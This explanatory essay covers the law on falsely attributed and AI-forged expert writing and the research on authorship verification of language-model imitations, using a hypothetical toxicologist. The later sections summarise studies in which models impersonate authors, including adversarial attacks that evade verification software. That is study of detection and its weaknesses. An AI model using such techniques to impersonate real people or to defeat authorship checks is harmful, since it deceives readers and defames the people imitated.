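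In Britain, the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. In 1998 the politician Alan Clark, who had published a bestselling diary, used it against the London *Evening Standard*, which was running a spoof column called "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary". The paper printed the real writer's name above the column, but the judge found that many readers would still think Clark had written it. Clark won on both false attribution and passing off.

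This is closer to Calder's problem than anything in the table. It does not require her to be famous or the essay to be an advertisement. It would cover the signed essay but not an unsigned imitation, and it would probably not cover "inspired by". It is unclear whether an essay that a model wrote with little human help counts as a literary work.

### Whether the law should go further

Supporters of broader rights can point to several ways Calder might lose. The essay may be advocacy rather than advertising, she may find it only after a year, or she may be too obscure for trademark law. The forger may be untraceable and the platform immune. Performers' unions and record companies have backed the NO FAKES Act for similar reasons. Oetken remarked that ordinary people may fear losing "dominion over their own identities", and a right that depended on fame would be of little use to family doctors.

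Critics oppose the new rights on free-speech grounds, partly because companies and politicians would have them as well as experts. Judge Alex Kozinski, who objected when his colleagues let Vanna White sue over a robot, argued that giving people control over anything that reminds the public of them takes material away from later artists and satirists. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says the NO FAKES Act would push platforms to delete lawful speech, because removing a video on request is safer than judging whether it is parody.

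Broader rights can also hurt the people they are meant to protect if those people can sell the rights. Oetken describes a case in which a society founded by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her business, because he had signed over his rights before he died. In another, a court ordered a social-media influencer to hand over her accounts to a company that had bought the trademark rights in her name, though an appeals court later set aside part of the order. A university or publisher might ask Calder to assign the rights in her replica as a condition of employment, and anyone who wanted to imitate her would then need only the employer's permission.

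These objections are much stronger against a right in style than against a right not to be named as the author of something one did not write. People can criticise Calder, parody her, learn from her or argue for the degreaser without using her signature. A rule like Britain's, with an exception for obvious parody and a time limit that starts when the person finds out about the false attribution, would give her a claim against the signed essay without giving anyone ownership of a style, such as writing in short sentences. It would not cover an essay under somebody else's byline that attributes an invented opinion to her.

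## Law on false statements, impersonation and hidden payment

An essay that attributes an invented opinion to Ruth Calder makes a false statement about her, no matter whose byline it carries. Some laws let her sue over that statement even if she doesn't own the rights to her name or style. Other laws protect readers from false endorsements and hidden payment. Public agencies mostly have to enforce this second group, because few readers will sue over a purchase as small as a bottle of degreaser.

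### What defamation requires

To win a defamation case in the United States, Calder would have to prove that:

- the defendant made a false statement of fact about her
- someone else read or heard it, which lawyers call publication
- it would damage her reputation
- the defendant was at fault

She would normally also have to prove a loss, but many states presume one when a written statement attacks someone's fitness for their profession. If she won, the court would usually award her money.

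How much fault Calder must prove depends on whether she is a public figure. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court has required public officials, and later public figures, to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A private person usually has to prove only carelessness. Publishing research doesn't make a scientist a public figure, as the court decided in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), after a senator ridiculed a researcher's federally funded work on aggression in monkeys. But Calder's letter to a regulator and her talks about household solvents might make her a public figure on that subject.

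Whether Calder is a private person or a public figure hardly matters in a claim against the agency, which knew that she hadn't written the essay. A magazine that printed the essay in good faith without checking might have to pay damages for its carelessness if she is a private person, but probably wouldn't if she is a public figure. Section 230 might protect a website in either case.

In England, Calder wouldn't have to prove that the statement was false or that the publisher was careless, because the publisher has to establish a defence such as truth. Harm would be harder to prove, because the Defamation Act 2013 would require her to show that the essay had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm to her reputation. New York and England both give her only a year to sue.

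### When the forgery is flattering

If the essay is accurate and well written, and the degreaser really is safe, it may be hard to say how the essay damages Calder. Dr Morgan Dockrell had this problem in London in the 1890s, when an advertisement claimed, without his consent, that he prescribed a mineral water called Sallyco and that it had helped his own gout. A jury found no libel, and in 1899 the Court of Appeal held that the unauthorised use of his name was not enough by itself to support a claim.

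Cyril Tolley, an amateur golf champion, had more success in court in 1931. The chocolate maker Fry had published a caricature of him with a bar of its chocolate sticking out of his pocket. The picture itself did not insult him, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people who knew amateur golf could infer that he had taken money for the advertisement, which would have disgraced an amateur.

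Calder could make Tolley's argument if readers would infer that she had sold her opinion. The agency's dishonesty makes this harder, because readers who don't know that the association paid for the essay have no reason to think that it paid her. The inference arises when a journalist reveals the funding, but the agency might then say that the journalist caused the damage.

She could also argue that the essay embarrasses her among toxicologists, even if everyone else admires it. In *Peck v. Tribune* (1909), a newspaper had run a whiskey advertisement that showed Elizabeth Peck's portrait and presented her as a nurse who recommended the drink. She was not a nurse and didn't drink. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes held that it was enough for a respectable part of the community to think less of her, since liability is "not a question of a majority vote". In *Ben-Oliel v. Press Publishing* (1929),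 New York's highest court allowed a specialist in the customs of Palestine to sue for libel after a newspaper put her name on an article with mistakes that other specialists would notice.

The Supreme Court went a little further in *Masson v. New Yorker* (1991), which concerned quotations that a psychoanalyst said a journalist had invented. An invented quotation can injure the supposed speaker, even if the facts in it are true, by suggesting an attitude the speaker doesn't hold. An essay in which Calder cheerfully applies a factory limit to toddlers would injure Calder in this way.

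A competent, flattering endorsement can be defamatory only if it implies that the expert took money, prejudged a case, broke a professional rule or made an error her peers would recognise. If the essay implies none of these, Calder probably has no defamation claim.

### False light and malicious falsehood

Many American states recognise a different claim, called false light, that does not require damage to reputation. The person suing must show that the defendant publicised something that gave a false impression of them, that a reasonable person would find this highly offensive, and that the defendant knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a magazine that prints a bad poem under a famous poet's name. The poet can sue even if the poem isn't bad enough to be libellous. The claim would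 be less certain if the poem were good, because a court might not find the false attribution highly offensive.

Whether Calder can sue for false light may depend on where Calder lives. California recognises the claim, but New York, Texas, Florida, Colorado and Minnesota do not. Courts that rejected it mostly thought it duplicated defamation, with fewer protections for speech. English law doesn't recognise it either.

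In England, a person can sue for malicious falsehood over a false statement even if it is not defamatory. In a case that the politician Rupert Allason brought over a *Daily Mirror* article, the Supreme Court of Judicature said a claimant must prove that the defendant published the words, that they were false, and that the publication was malicious. The claimant must usually also show a financial loss, or that the words were likely to cause one.

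The actor Gorden Kaye used this claim in 1990. Journalists from the *Sunday Sport* had got into his hospital room while he was recovering from a head injury, and the paper planned to say that he had agreed to an interview. The Court of Appeal barred the paper from saying he had consented, because he could have sold his story and the false statement would have made it worth less. A television doctor who sells endorsements could argue the same way, but Calder, who refuses on principle to sell them, has a weaker case.

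### Alan Clark's diary

Britain's right against false attribution avoids most of these difficulties, because a false byline is unlawful even if the supposed author doesn't lose money or look bad. The right comes from section 84 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, and Alan Clark used it against the *Evening Standard*.

Associated Newspapers ran a spoof diary of Alan Clark every week from 27 March 1997, according to The Independent's law report. It appeared beside Clark's photograph, with a short introduction explaining that Peter Bradshaw, whose name was in capitals, had imagined how Clark might have recorded events. According to the summary of *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, the court had to decide whether the column had misled a substantial number of readers for more than a moment. Mr Justice Lightman found that it had, and said it was no defence that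 they would have understood if they had been "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent". He ordered the publisher to change how it presented the column and to pay Clark's costs, The Independent reported.

Judges in defamation cases assume a more careful reader. In 1995 the House of Lords rejected a libel claim by two actors from the soap opera *Neighbours*, whose faces a newspaper had printed on other people's bodies in pornographic poses. The article explained that the pictures came from a computer game made without the actors' consent, and the judges assumed that an ordinary reader would read the article. But in *Mark v Associated Newspapers Limited* (2002), the Court of Appeal said that a denial printed with an allegation removes the sting only in the very clearest cases, because "mud sticks". Still, a notice that says "Ruth Calder did not write this" would help the publisher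 more against a defamation claim than against a claim like Clark's.

Under section 84, someone who puts a falsely attributed essay online infringes the right only if they know, or have reason to believe, that the attribution is false. A website that publishes one in good faith is therefore not liable until Calder notifies it. The right lasts for 20 years after death, so it would protect the name of the television doctor Michael Mosley until 2044. But for films it covers only false claims about who directed them, so a deepfake video of Mosley would infringe it only if a court treated the script as a literary work and found that the video named him as the script's author.

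### Defamation suits over AI output

People have begun to sue AI companies over false statements that nobody intended. Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought the first case to reach a decision. A journalist, Fred Riehl, had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that ChatGPT's answer included a claim that Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money, although he had no part in the lawsuit.

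A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 for three independent reasons, which Tedone (2026) sets out in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he had no damages to recover. The test of meaning in American libel law is whether the words would "reasonably appear to state or imply assertions of objective fact", a phrase that UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes from an Arizona case. Riehl knew that ChatGPT could make things up and soon found that the claim was false.

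This reasoning helps a company that runs a clone of Calder and tells users they are talking to a machine, but it doesn't help the agency, whose readers see a professor's byline and no warning.

In February 2026 Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that early results favoured AI developers, and in June Benesch's *When ChatGPT Lies* (2026) still described the lawsuits as struggling. Claimants have done better since. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google after its chatbot invented a criminal record for him. According to Digital Watch's *Defamation risks emerge in Google AI chatbot lawsuit*, Google argued that the chatbot had not legally published anything, that no identifiable audience had relied on its answers, and that users had seen warnings. On 24 July 2026 Google failed to get the case dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative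 Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

In September a federal judge in Illinois let part of a similar suit against Google proceed. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described him as serving a life sentence for murder. One summary added "according to Wikipedia", though Keene says in his complaint that the Wikipedia article contained no such claim. If so, the summary also used Wikipedia's authority without basis. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene now alleges the false statements continued into late September, long after he had complained. A company that continues after a warning will find it harder to deny fault, so an expert who finds a faulty clone has reason to complain in writing.

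German courts have gone further. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) describes a ruling in a case about two publishers whom AI Overviews had falsely linked to scams. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, not as protected search results, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). By late October a second German court had taken the same view of AI answers. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce a False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) explains that such answers can be false even when each fact is true, because the software merges two people or companies.

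Few of these cases involve experts. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Tracker of tort lawsuits v AI companies* (2025) counted six American defamation suits against AI companies by November 2025. Browning (2026), *Libel by Chatbot?* and the later reports bring the number of claimants to ten: a mayor, an aerospace lecturer, a radio host, an activist, a solar company, an auction house, Keene, a man in a dispute with the US securities regulator, and the two Munich publishers. Only the lecturer, Jeffery Battle, relies on his expertise for his work, and he complained that Microsoft's Bing had confused him with a convicted terrorist of almost the same name. None of the ten sued over an opinion or endorsement that an AI had invented.

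The list is probably incomplete, but the gap has a plausible explanation. These claimants could sue because the mistake came from a large company's own product, whereas an expert impersonated in a deepfake selling supplements usually doesn't know who made it.

### Endorsements and reviews under US consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act without showing that an expert was harmed. It must prove that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choice. Consumers cannot sue under the Act themselves.

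The FTC's Endorsement Guides explain how it applies section 5 to testimonials. They are not binding rules. They treat any advertising message as an endorsement if consumers would take it for the opinion of someone other than the advertiser, and they say that:

- an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion
- an expert must have the relevant expertise and must have used it to evaluate the product, as thoroughly as others in the field would think necessary
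- the advertisement must clearly disclose any connection, such as a fee, that readers wouldn't expect and that might affect how much they trust the endorsement

The forged essay fails on every point. If Calder had written it herself after proper tests but hidden her fee, it would fail only on disclosure. In November 2023 the FTC warned two trade associations, one for drinks companies and one for sugar producers, and a dozen dietitians and other influencers about posts that promoted the sweetener aspartame or sugar without adequate disclosure.

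The solvent makers couldn't avoid the Act just because their association is a nonprofit. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the Act covers nonprofit associations that bring substantial economic benefits to profit-making members. They would have a better defence if the essay never mentioned a product and only urged regulators not to restrict the solvent, because the First Amendment protects political argument much more strongly than advertising.

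The FTC often struggles to recover money under section 5. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, it can no longer use the power it had relied on for decades to go straight to court for refunds. But if a company breaks a specific FTC rule, the agency can seek refunds and civil penalties, which can exceed $50,000 per violation.

One such rule, in force since October 2024, covers fake reviews and testimonials. It prohibits businesses from creating, selling or buying reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists or has used the product, and from spreading testimonials that they knew or should have known were fake. It also bars a company from presenting a website it controls as an independent source of reviews of the type of product it sells. In December 2025 the FTC warned ten companies about possible violations.

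The rule fits fake customers and celebrities better than fake experts. It covers testimonials from consumers and well-known people, but has no separate category for a little-known toxicologist who evaluates a product without using it. It would clearly cover a deepfake in which a famous television doctor praises the pills he takes.

### The FTC's impersonation rule

Another FTC rule, the *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024), took effect on 1 April 2024 and prohibits impersonating government bodies, businesses, and their officials or agents. The FTC notes that such impersonation was already illegal and that the rule mainly lets the agency seek refunds and penalties.

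The FTC proposed extending the rule to individuals at the same time. Mintz's *Proposed FTC Rule Would Hold AI Companies Liable for "Deepfake" Impersonation Scams* (2024) quotes the draft, which would have made it illegal to "materially and falsely pose as" an individual or to misrepresent an individual's endorsement in commerce. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that the draft defined individuals as "real or fictitious", so it would have covered Kilo's invented Dr. Elizabeth Hartman as well as Calder. It would also have made companies liable for supplying tools that they knew, or had reason to know, impostors would use. The FTC's example was an AI platform that creates images, video or text.

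Technology companies objected most strongly to that last part. Chamber of Progress (2024), an industry group, argued that it would force developers to foresee every misuse of their models or face steep penalties, and that it could also apply to parody and commentary. In December 2024 the FTC decided not to pursue that part "at this time" and scheduled a hearing for 17 January 2025 on the ban on impersonating individuals.

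The FTC does not appear to have adopted the extension. The proposal would have changed the rule's title, but an FTC (2026) announcement on 24 September still calls it the rule on impersonating "Government and Businesses". The agency is now asking whether to amend the rule to cover online platforms that help scammers by optimising their advertisements. In its notice, quoted in MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the agency says that platforms profit from optimising advertisements "regardless of whether the third parties are legitimate".

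The existing rule may still cover some impersonation of experts, because it counts employees as officers of an organisation and nonprofit bodies as businesses. The agency that signs an essay "Professor Ruth Calder" and names her university is arguably posing as a university employee. That argument seems to be untested, and it would do little to protect a retired scientist.

The FTC has used the rule to secure more than $80 million for consumers and take down 19 websites that impersonated the agency, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). The announcement mentions no case about an expert. State laws on digital replicas fill part of the gap, and they increasingly impose criminal as well as civil liability, according to Wiley's *Is This Real?* (2026).

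### Posing as a licensed professional

Many laws protect a professional title instead of a person. In Britain, for example, it is a crime to pretend to be a registered doctor. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's rules on professional titles to AI. Companies that develop or deploy an AI system may not suggest, through titles, letters or phrases in its advertising or answers, that a licensed human is giving the advice. The boards that license health professionals enforce the law and can seek court orders, and each prohibited term counts as a separate violation. Illinois went further in August 2025 by banning AI systems from providing therapy, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

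These laws would help users of a chatbot that calls itself a doctor, even if it isn't modelled on a real one. They would do little for Calder, because a university toxicologist usually has no health licence that an imitator could falsely claim. AB 489 also concerns AI systems, so it probably doesn't cover an essay that a model writes and a person publishes.

### British rules on advertising and medicines

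British advertising rules are stricter than American ones about expert endorsements, including genuine ones. Under the code that the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces, advertisers must hold evidence that a testimonial is genuine, along with contact details for the person who gave it. An advertiser that can't produce the evidence has broken the code, and the ASA doesn't have to show that the endorsement is false. The ASA can ban the advertisement and publish its ruling, but it cannot impose fines.

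Food law, which covers supplements, prohibits health claims that refer to recommendations by individual doctors or other health professionals. Medicines regulations also prohibit advertising medicines to the public with recommendations from scientists, health professionals or celebrities, and doing so is a criminal offence. David Taylor-Robinson's supposed endorsement of a menopause probiotic would therefore have been unlawful in a British advertisement even if it had been real.

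Hidden payment is also illegal in itself. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bars companies from paying for editorial content that promotes a product without making the payment clear, and from commissioning fake reviews. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court. The degreaser essay would break this law if a solvent manufacturer secretly paid for it and it promoted the manufacturer's product, regardless of who signed it.

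### Liability along the chain

The most useful American precedent on affiliates is the LeadClick case. LeadClick managed a network of affiliates for LeanSpa, a seller of weight-loss pills, and some of them advertised the pills on fake news sites with invented reporters and reader comments. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld an order for LeadClick to give up $11.9 million, reasoning that a company is liable if it knows about a deception and either takes part in it or has the authority to control it. A seller that writes strict rules for affiliates but never checks what they post cannot rely on the rules alone, although the FTC would still have to connect the affiliate to the seller.

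Companies that supply the AI model face less legal risk. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews from very little information, and barred it from selling such a service. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, which fits its decision to drop the proposed liability for suppliers. James Grimmelmann, a law professor whom Fortune interviewed about Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, called stopping AI systems from making false statements "an honestly difficult problem". A forged essay is a different problem because the model does what the customer asked.

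For the degreaser essay and its video equivalents, liability looks roughly like this:

| Party | Claims that fit best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Deceptive endorsement, hidden payment, defamation if it approved the essay | Proving what it knew, and free-speech defences for advocacy |
| Affiliate | Deceptive endorsement, fake testimonials | Often anonymous or abroad |
| Maker, such as the agency | Defamation, false light, false attribution | Finding out who it is |
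| Model provider | Few, unless its own product attaches the expert's name | It neither chose the message nor published it |
| Platform or website | False attribution in Britain once it knows, advertising law if it helped create the advertisement | Immunity in the United States |

Regulators are pressing platforms hardest. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson warned in August 2026 that social media companies could face lawsuits and penalties if they facilitate scams by "burying their head in the sand" (Miller, 2026, *US FTC chair warns social media companies over scam ads*). Law360's *FTC Eyes Tech Cos.' Profits In Fight Against Online Scam Ads* quotes the agency's complaint that the companies "internalize the revenue but externalize the risk". In Britain, CMS's *Deepfake 'doctors'* (2026) argues that both the makers of deepfakes and the platforms that host them could be liable to doctors for breach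 of privacy, passing off and defamation.

### Why few cases start

Calder can ask a court to make the platform reveal who posted the essay. In the US, her lawyer would sue an unnamed defendant and then subpoena the platform. In England, her lawyer would seek a disclosure order. Either process can cost thousands of pounds and reveal only a throwaway email address. If the poster turns out to be a seller in another country, she may also need lawyers there to enforce a judgment.

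Buyers have even less reason to sue. In the earlier example of the thermometer leg video, 73 people each spent £30, a total of £2,190, which might pay a lawyer for a day. The affiliate earned £438. A penalty of $50,000, or about £38,000, would make such videos unprofitable on average if regulators imposed it on more than

438 / 38,000 ≈ 1.2%

of them, or about one in 87. That is a modest target, but regulators would have to find the affiliates and collect the money. They also tend to choose cases with large total losses, and an essay that only makes readers feel relaxed about a solvent may produce no measurable loss at all.

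Even if Calder finds the agency, it can say that she wrote the essay, or that she approved it by phone and now regrets it. In most of these claims, she would then have to prove that the words are not hers.

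## Telling an imitation from the expert's own writing

To show that the essay isn't hers, Ruth Calder can ask a forensic linguist to compare it with writing known to be hers. This is called authorship verification, and it has exposed imitators before. Jamie Starbuck (not the activist who sued Google) murdered his wife Debbie on a cruise in 2012 and then sent emails in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons, so he used them too. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts that the linguists on the case detected the imitation because he used semicolons for a different grammatical purpose than she did.

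The language model imitating Calder may have had dozens of her papers to work from. Software now also does much of the comparing.

### Comparing a text with known writing

The linguist starts by collecting plenty of writing that Calder definitely produced, ideally of the same kind as the disputed essay. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) tested a verification program called LUAR on blog posts averaging about 200 words. When it compared single posts, it scored a pair by the same author as more alike than a pair by different authors 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With five posts, the figure was 96%.

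The program then turns each text into numbers. Some methods count short strings of characters or common words. Others first hide the subject matter, because two toxicologists might look like the same person if both write about solvents. These methods replace nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with labels for their part of speech, leaving punctuation and small words such as "although" and "of". LUAR converts a whole text into a long list of numbers, known as a vector. Its developers trained it on a huge number of Reddit posts so that posts by the same person get similar vectors and posts by different people get dissimilar ones. It is hard to tell which writing habits these numbers reflect.

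The next step is to measure the distance between the vectors, usually with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and grows as the angle widens.

A distance below a certain threshold suggests that two texts have the same author. Researchers set the threshold using texts whose authors they know. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, used Amazon reviews of about 700 words. They compared 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same author, one pair per reviewer, with 2,144 pairs by different authors. Same-author pairs were 0.1967 apart on average, and different-author pairs were 0.3713 apart. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.2648.

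Suppose one disputed review lies 0.20 from a reviewer's known writing and another lies 0.30 from it:

- 0.20 is below 0.2648, so the first counts as the reviewer's own
- 0.30 is above 0.2648, so the second counts as someone else's

These verdicts hide how close each decision was. Forensic scientists therefore prefer a likelihood ratio, which here is

how often same-author pairs lie at this distance / how often different-author pairs do

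Gupta and Ishihara report that the two averages are 2.46 standard deviations apart, which makes one standard deviation about 0.071. If both sets of distances followed bell curves with that spread, the ratio at 0.20 would be about 18, which is fairly strong evidence that the reviewer wrote the text. At 0.30 it would be about 0.57, which favours a different author by less than 2 to 1, so the second verdict is barely better than a guess. The real curves must differ somewhat from these, because the best threshold is not halfway between the averages, but a more careful calculation would still show much stronger evidence at 0.20 than at 0.30.

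### How well language models' imitations do

Gupta and Ishihara then asked six language models to imitate the 100 reviewers whose reviews were most alike. They showed each model three reviews by one person and asked for a new review of a different kind of product. One version of the request was short, and another described what to imitate and told the model not to copy sentences. The models wrote 2,400 reviews in all.

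| Model | Average distance from the reviewer's own writing | Imitations below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.435 | 0% |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |

Four of the six wrote reviews that were further from their targets than two unrelated reviewers usually are from each other, and Claude's were about as far.

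Gemini did best largely by copying. Between 690 and 743 of its sentences, depending on the request, were identical to sentences in the reviews it had seen. The reviewers repeated only 58 sentences between the two groups of their own reviews. In one case, Gemini copied a complaint about how hard it would be to convince Fitbit to add a feature, changing only "fitbit" to "the developers". Telling Gemini not to copy made little difference, although the same instruction worked on some of the other models.

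A forger who copied sentences from Calder's published papers would be easy to catch, since anyone can search for a sentence. Verification software on its own would miss the copying, because the sentences really are in her style. The other models mostly had the opposite fault, repeating the reviewers' phrases less than the reviewers did. People have favourite expressions, and an imitation without them can look wrong even when the tone is right.

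The results also say something about how much a match is worth. Gupta and Ishihara had picked reviewers whose genuine reviews all fell within the threshold of one another. If a disputed review by one of them also falls within it, the likelihood ratio for a genuine review over a Gemini imitation is therefore at most

1 / 0.325 ≈ 3

Against a Claude imitation, the likelihood ratio for a match could be as high as 1 / 0.025 = 40. A match can therefore be strong or weak evidence depending on which model a forger used, and the linguist will rarely know which one it was. All six models date from late 2025 or earlier, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

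Zeng and Nini asked a similar question about an older model, GPT-4o, using more methods of detecting imitation. They had it rewrite one person's text in another's style, using emails from 76 employees of the energy company Enron, text messages from 46 people and tweets from 60. Their prompts ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which GPT-4o drafted three plans and five versions and voted on the best. They tested the rewritten texts with six verification methods and converted the scores into likelihood ratios.

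The six methods mostly rejected the imitations in all three genres, though one of them, AdHominem, was usually undecided. The elaborate requests did no better than the simple one. The methods were most confident about tweets and least confident about emails. LUAR even rejected the imitated emails 69% more often than it rejected genuine emails by the wrong person.

Zeng and Nini think GPT-4o's imitations were detectable because their wording varied too much. In every genre, they had a wider vocabulary and less repetition than the real writers' texts. Zeng and Nini suspect that programs like LUAR were partly detecting machine writing rather than a mismatch with the target's style. Sawant's results fit this explanation. On a scale where higher scores mean more similar writing, two sets of posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756, and posts by two different bloggers averaged 0.626. Imitations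 by a small open model scored only 0.484 to 0.508 against the blogger they were meant to copy, so they were less like their target than another blogger's posts typically were.

The genre matters a great deal. In tests on the writing of 400 people, the verification software in *Catch Me If You Can?* accepted an imitation as the real person's work in:

- 95% to 97% of cases for news articles
- about 96% for emails
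- 50% to 66% for Reddit posts
- 17% to 21% for blog posts

The first figure is weak evidence of successful imitation. Models given only a summary of the article, and none of the journalist's writing, still passed 93% to 94% of the time. The software compared each imitation with the original article about the same events, so it was probably responding to the subject. Three of the six methods in Zeng and Nini's study hid the subject before comparing texts.

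Imitators who set out to beat the software can do much better. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) used language models to attack one accurate verification program. Up to 78% of attempts to pass for a particular author succeeded, as did up to 92% of attempts to disguise who had written a text. These are the best results against a single program, whereas the other studies mostly measured the results of simple requests, so both sets of findings could easily be true. A sponsor has reason to make the extra effort if it expects a lawsuit, but not if it only wants to get past a busy web editor.

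### From product reviews to published experts

These results may not apply well to Calder. The studies compare reviews with reviews and emails with emails, but the disputed essay is a popular article for a health website, while Calder's known writing is mostly journal papers, many of which her co-authors partly wrote and editors then changed. A large distance between them might only mean that she writes differently for consumers than for toxicologists. Her letter to the regulator and her two public talks would be better for comparison, but they add up to very little text. Gupta and Ishihara list formal essays, scientific abstracts and comparisons across genres among the things that still need testing. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review of the field, argues that language models make older calls for rigorous validation more urgent.

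Shared subject matter can also make an imitation harder to detect. An essay about solvents shares its vocabulary with nearly everything Calder has published. If software accepts news articles as a writer's own mainly because of their topic, it might accept any competent essay about solvents as hers.

Gupta and Ishihara also found that the more alike a person's reviews were, the more closely most of the models imitated them, with a correlation of 0.66 for Gemini. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Peer review pushes scientists towards consistency, so Calder may be easier to imitate than the average Amazon reviewer, even if her habit of opening with the dose is distinctive.

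The most serious gap in the evidence concerns fine-tuning. The studies of reviews, messages, news and blogs all relied on prompting, and Sawant concludes that a closer imitation probably requires further training on the person's writing. Chakrabarty and colleagues did this in their experiment with award-winning authors. For 26 of the 30 authors, readers significantly preferred the fine-tuned model's imitation to a trained human writer's on faithfulness to the author's style. The experiment tested the imitations on readers and AI detectors, but not on authorship verification software. Nobody seems to have tested that software on a model fine-tuned on a published expert's writing, although Calder's papers are easy to get and fine-tuning is cheap.

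Being well published helps in one way, because the newest language models can often identify who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave these models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named a co-author of 46% of scientific preprints and the reviewer behind 78% of peer reviews from the Nature group of journals, all published after its training data ended. When its stated confidence was 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time.

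A model's ability to identify a writer depends on how much of that person's work was probably in its training data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of short stories by authors it rated as very familiar, 20% of those by moderately familiar authors, and none of the 91 by unknown authors. For scientific papers, the topic and references presumably also help. A famous toxicologist could therefore use such a model to quickly check a disputed text, but one with few publications probably couldn't. Recognising an author's genuine work is a different task from rejecting a good forgery, and a model that has seen enough of someone's prose to recognise it may also be better at copying it.

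### When forgeries are rare

Even a good test misleads people who ignore how common forgeries are. Suppose a health publisher checks every essay that arrives under an expert's name. The test flags 80% of forgeries and 4% of genuine essays, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.04 = 20 in favour of forgery. If one essay in 100 is forged, the odds before the test are 1 to 99, and afterwards they are

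1/99 × 20 = 20/99

or about 17%. Counting essays gives the same answer. Of 10,000 essays, 100 are forged and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 396 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 80 of the 476 flagged essays are forgeries, and a publisher that rejected all of them would turn away about five honest experts for every forger it stopped.

This makes automatic rejection a bad policy, but the flag is still useful. It narrows 10,000 essays to 476, few enough for the publisher to email each supposed author and ask whether they wrote the essay.

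In Calder's dispute, the agency says she wrote the essay and she says she didn't, so a judge might instead begin at even odds. The same result would then raise the probability of forgery to 20/21, or 95%. If experts deny only one in ten of their genuine essays, as in the earlier example, her denial multiplies the odds of forgery by another 10, making them 200 to 1.

That calculation assumes the only alternative to forgery is that Calder wrote the essay herself. The agency could claim that a model drafted the essay and she approved it, in which case the prose could differ from her usual style even though she had consented. If 60% of such drafts failed the test, compared with 80% of forgeries, the likelihood ratio would be only 0.80 / 0.60 ≈ 1.3, and the linguist's evidence would do little to distinguish a forgery from a draft she approved.

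The agency's story is also plausible. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people write personal texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some from scratch and some by editing an AI draft until it suited them. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's own style. But on LUAR's measure, the edited versions were still closer to AI text, and to other people's edited drafts, than to what the same people wrote alone. The participants thought the edited drafts represented their style just as well as their own unaided writing. Verification software could therefore reject a text that its real author had edited and was happy to sign.

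### Why detecting AI text does not detect forgery

Another test is to check whether a machine wrote the essay, and programs are now very good at recognising text that is entirely AI-written. Desai and colleagues tested them on more than 36,000 documents. The commercial detector Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts and flagged none of the 9,687 English texts known to be written by people. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model, caught the same share and flagged one human text. Many people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* when it asked Claude in May 2026 whether AI had written a prize-winning story, but the newest models can recognise AI writing.

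The trouble is that the essay could have come about in four ways:

| | Calder wrote or approved it | She had no part in it |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the prose | Ordinary essay | Human forgery |
| A model wrote the prose | AI-assisted essay | AI forgery |

An AI detector tries to tell whether a machine or a person wrote a text, which is the difference between the rows of this table. Calder's dispute is about the columns, which show whether the words are really the expert's. A detector would normally pass a human forgery, such as the praise of mineral water falsely attributed to Dr Dockrell in the 1890s.

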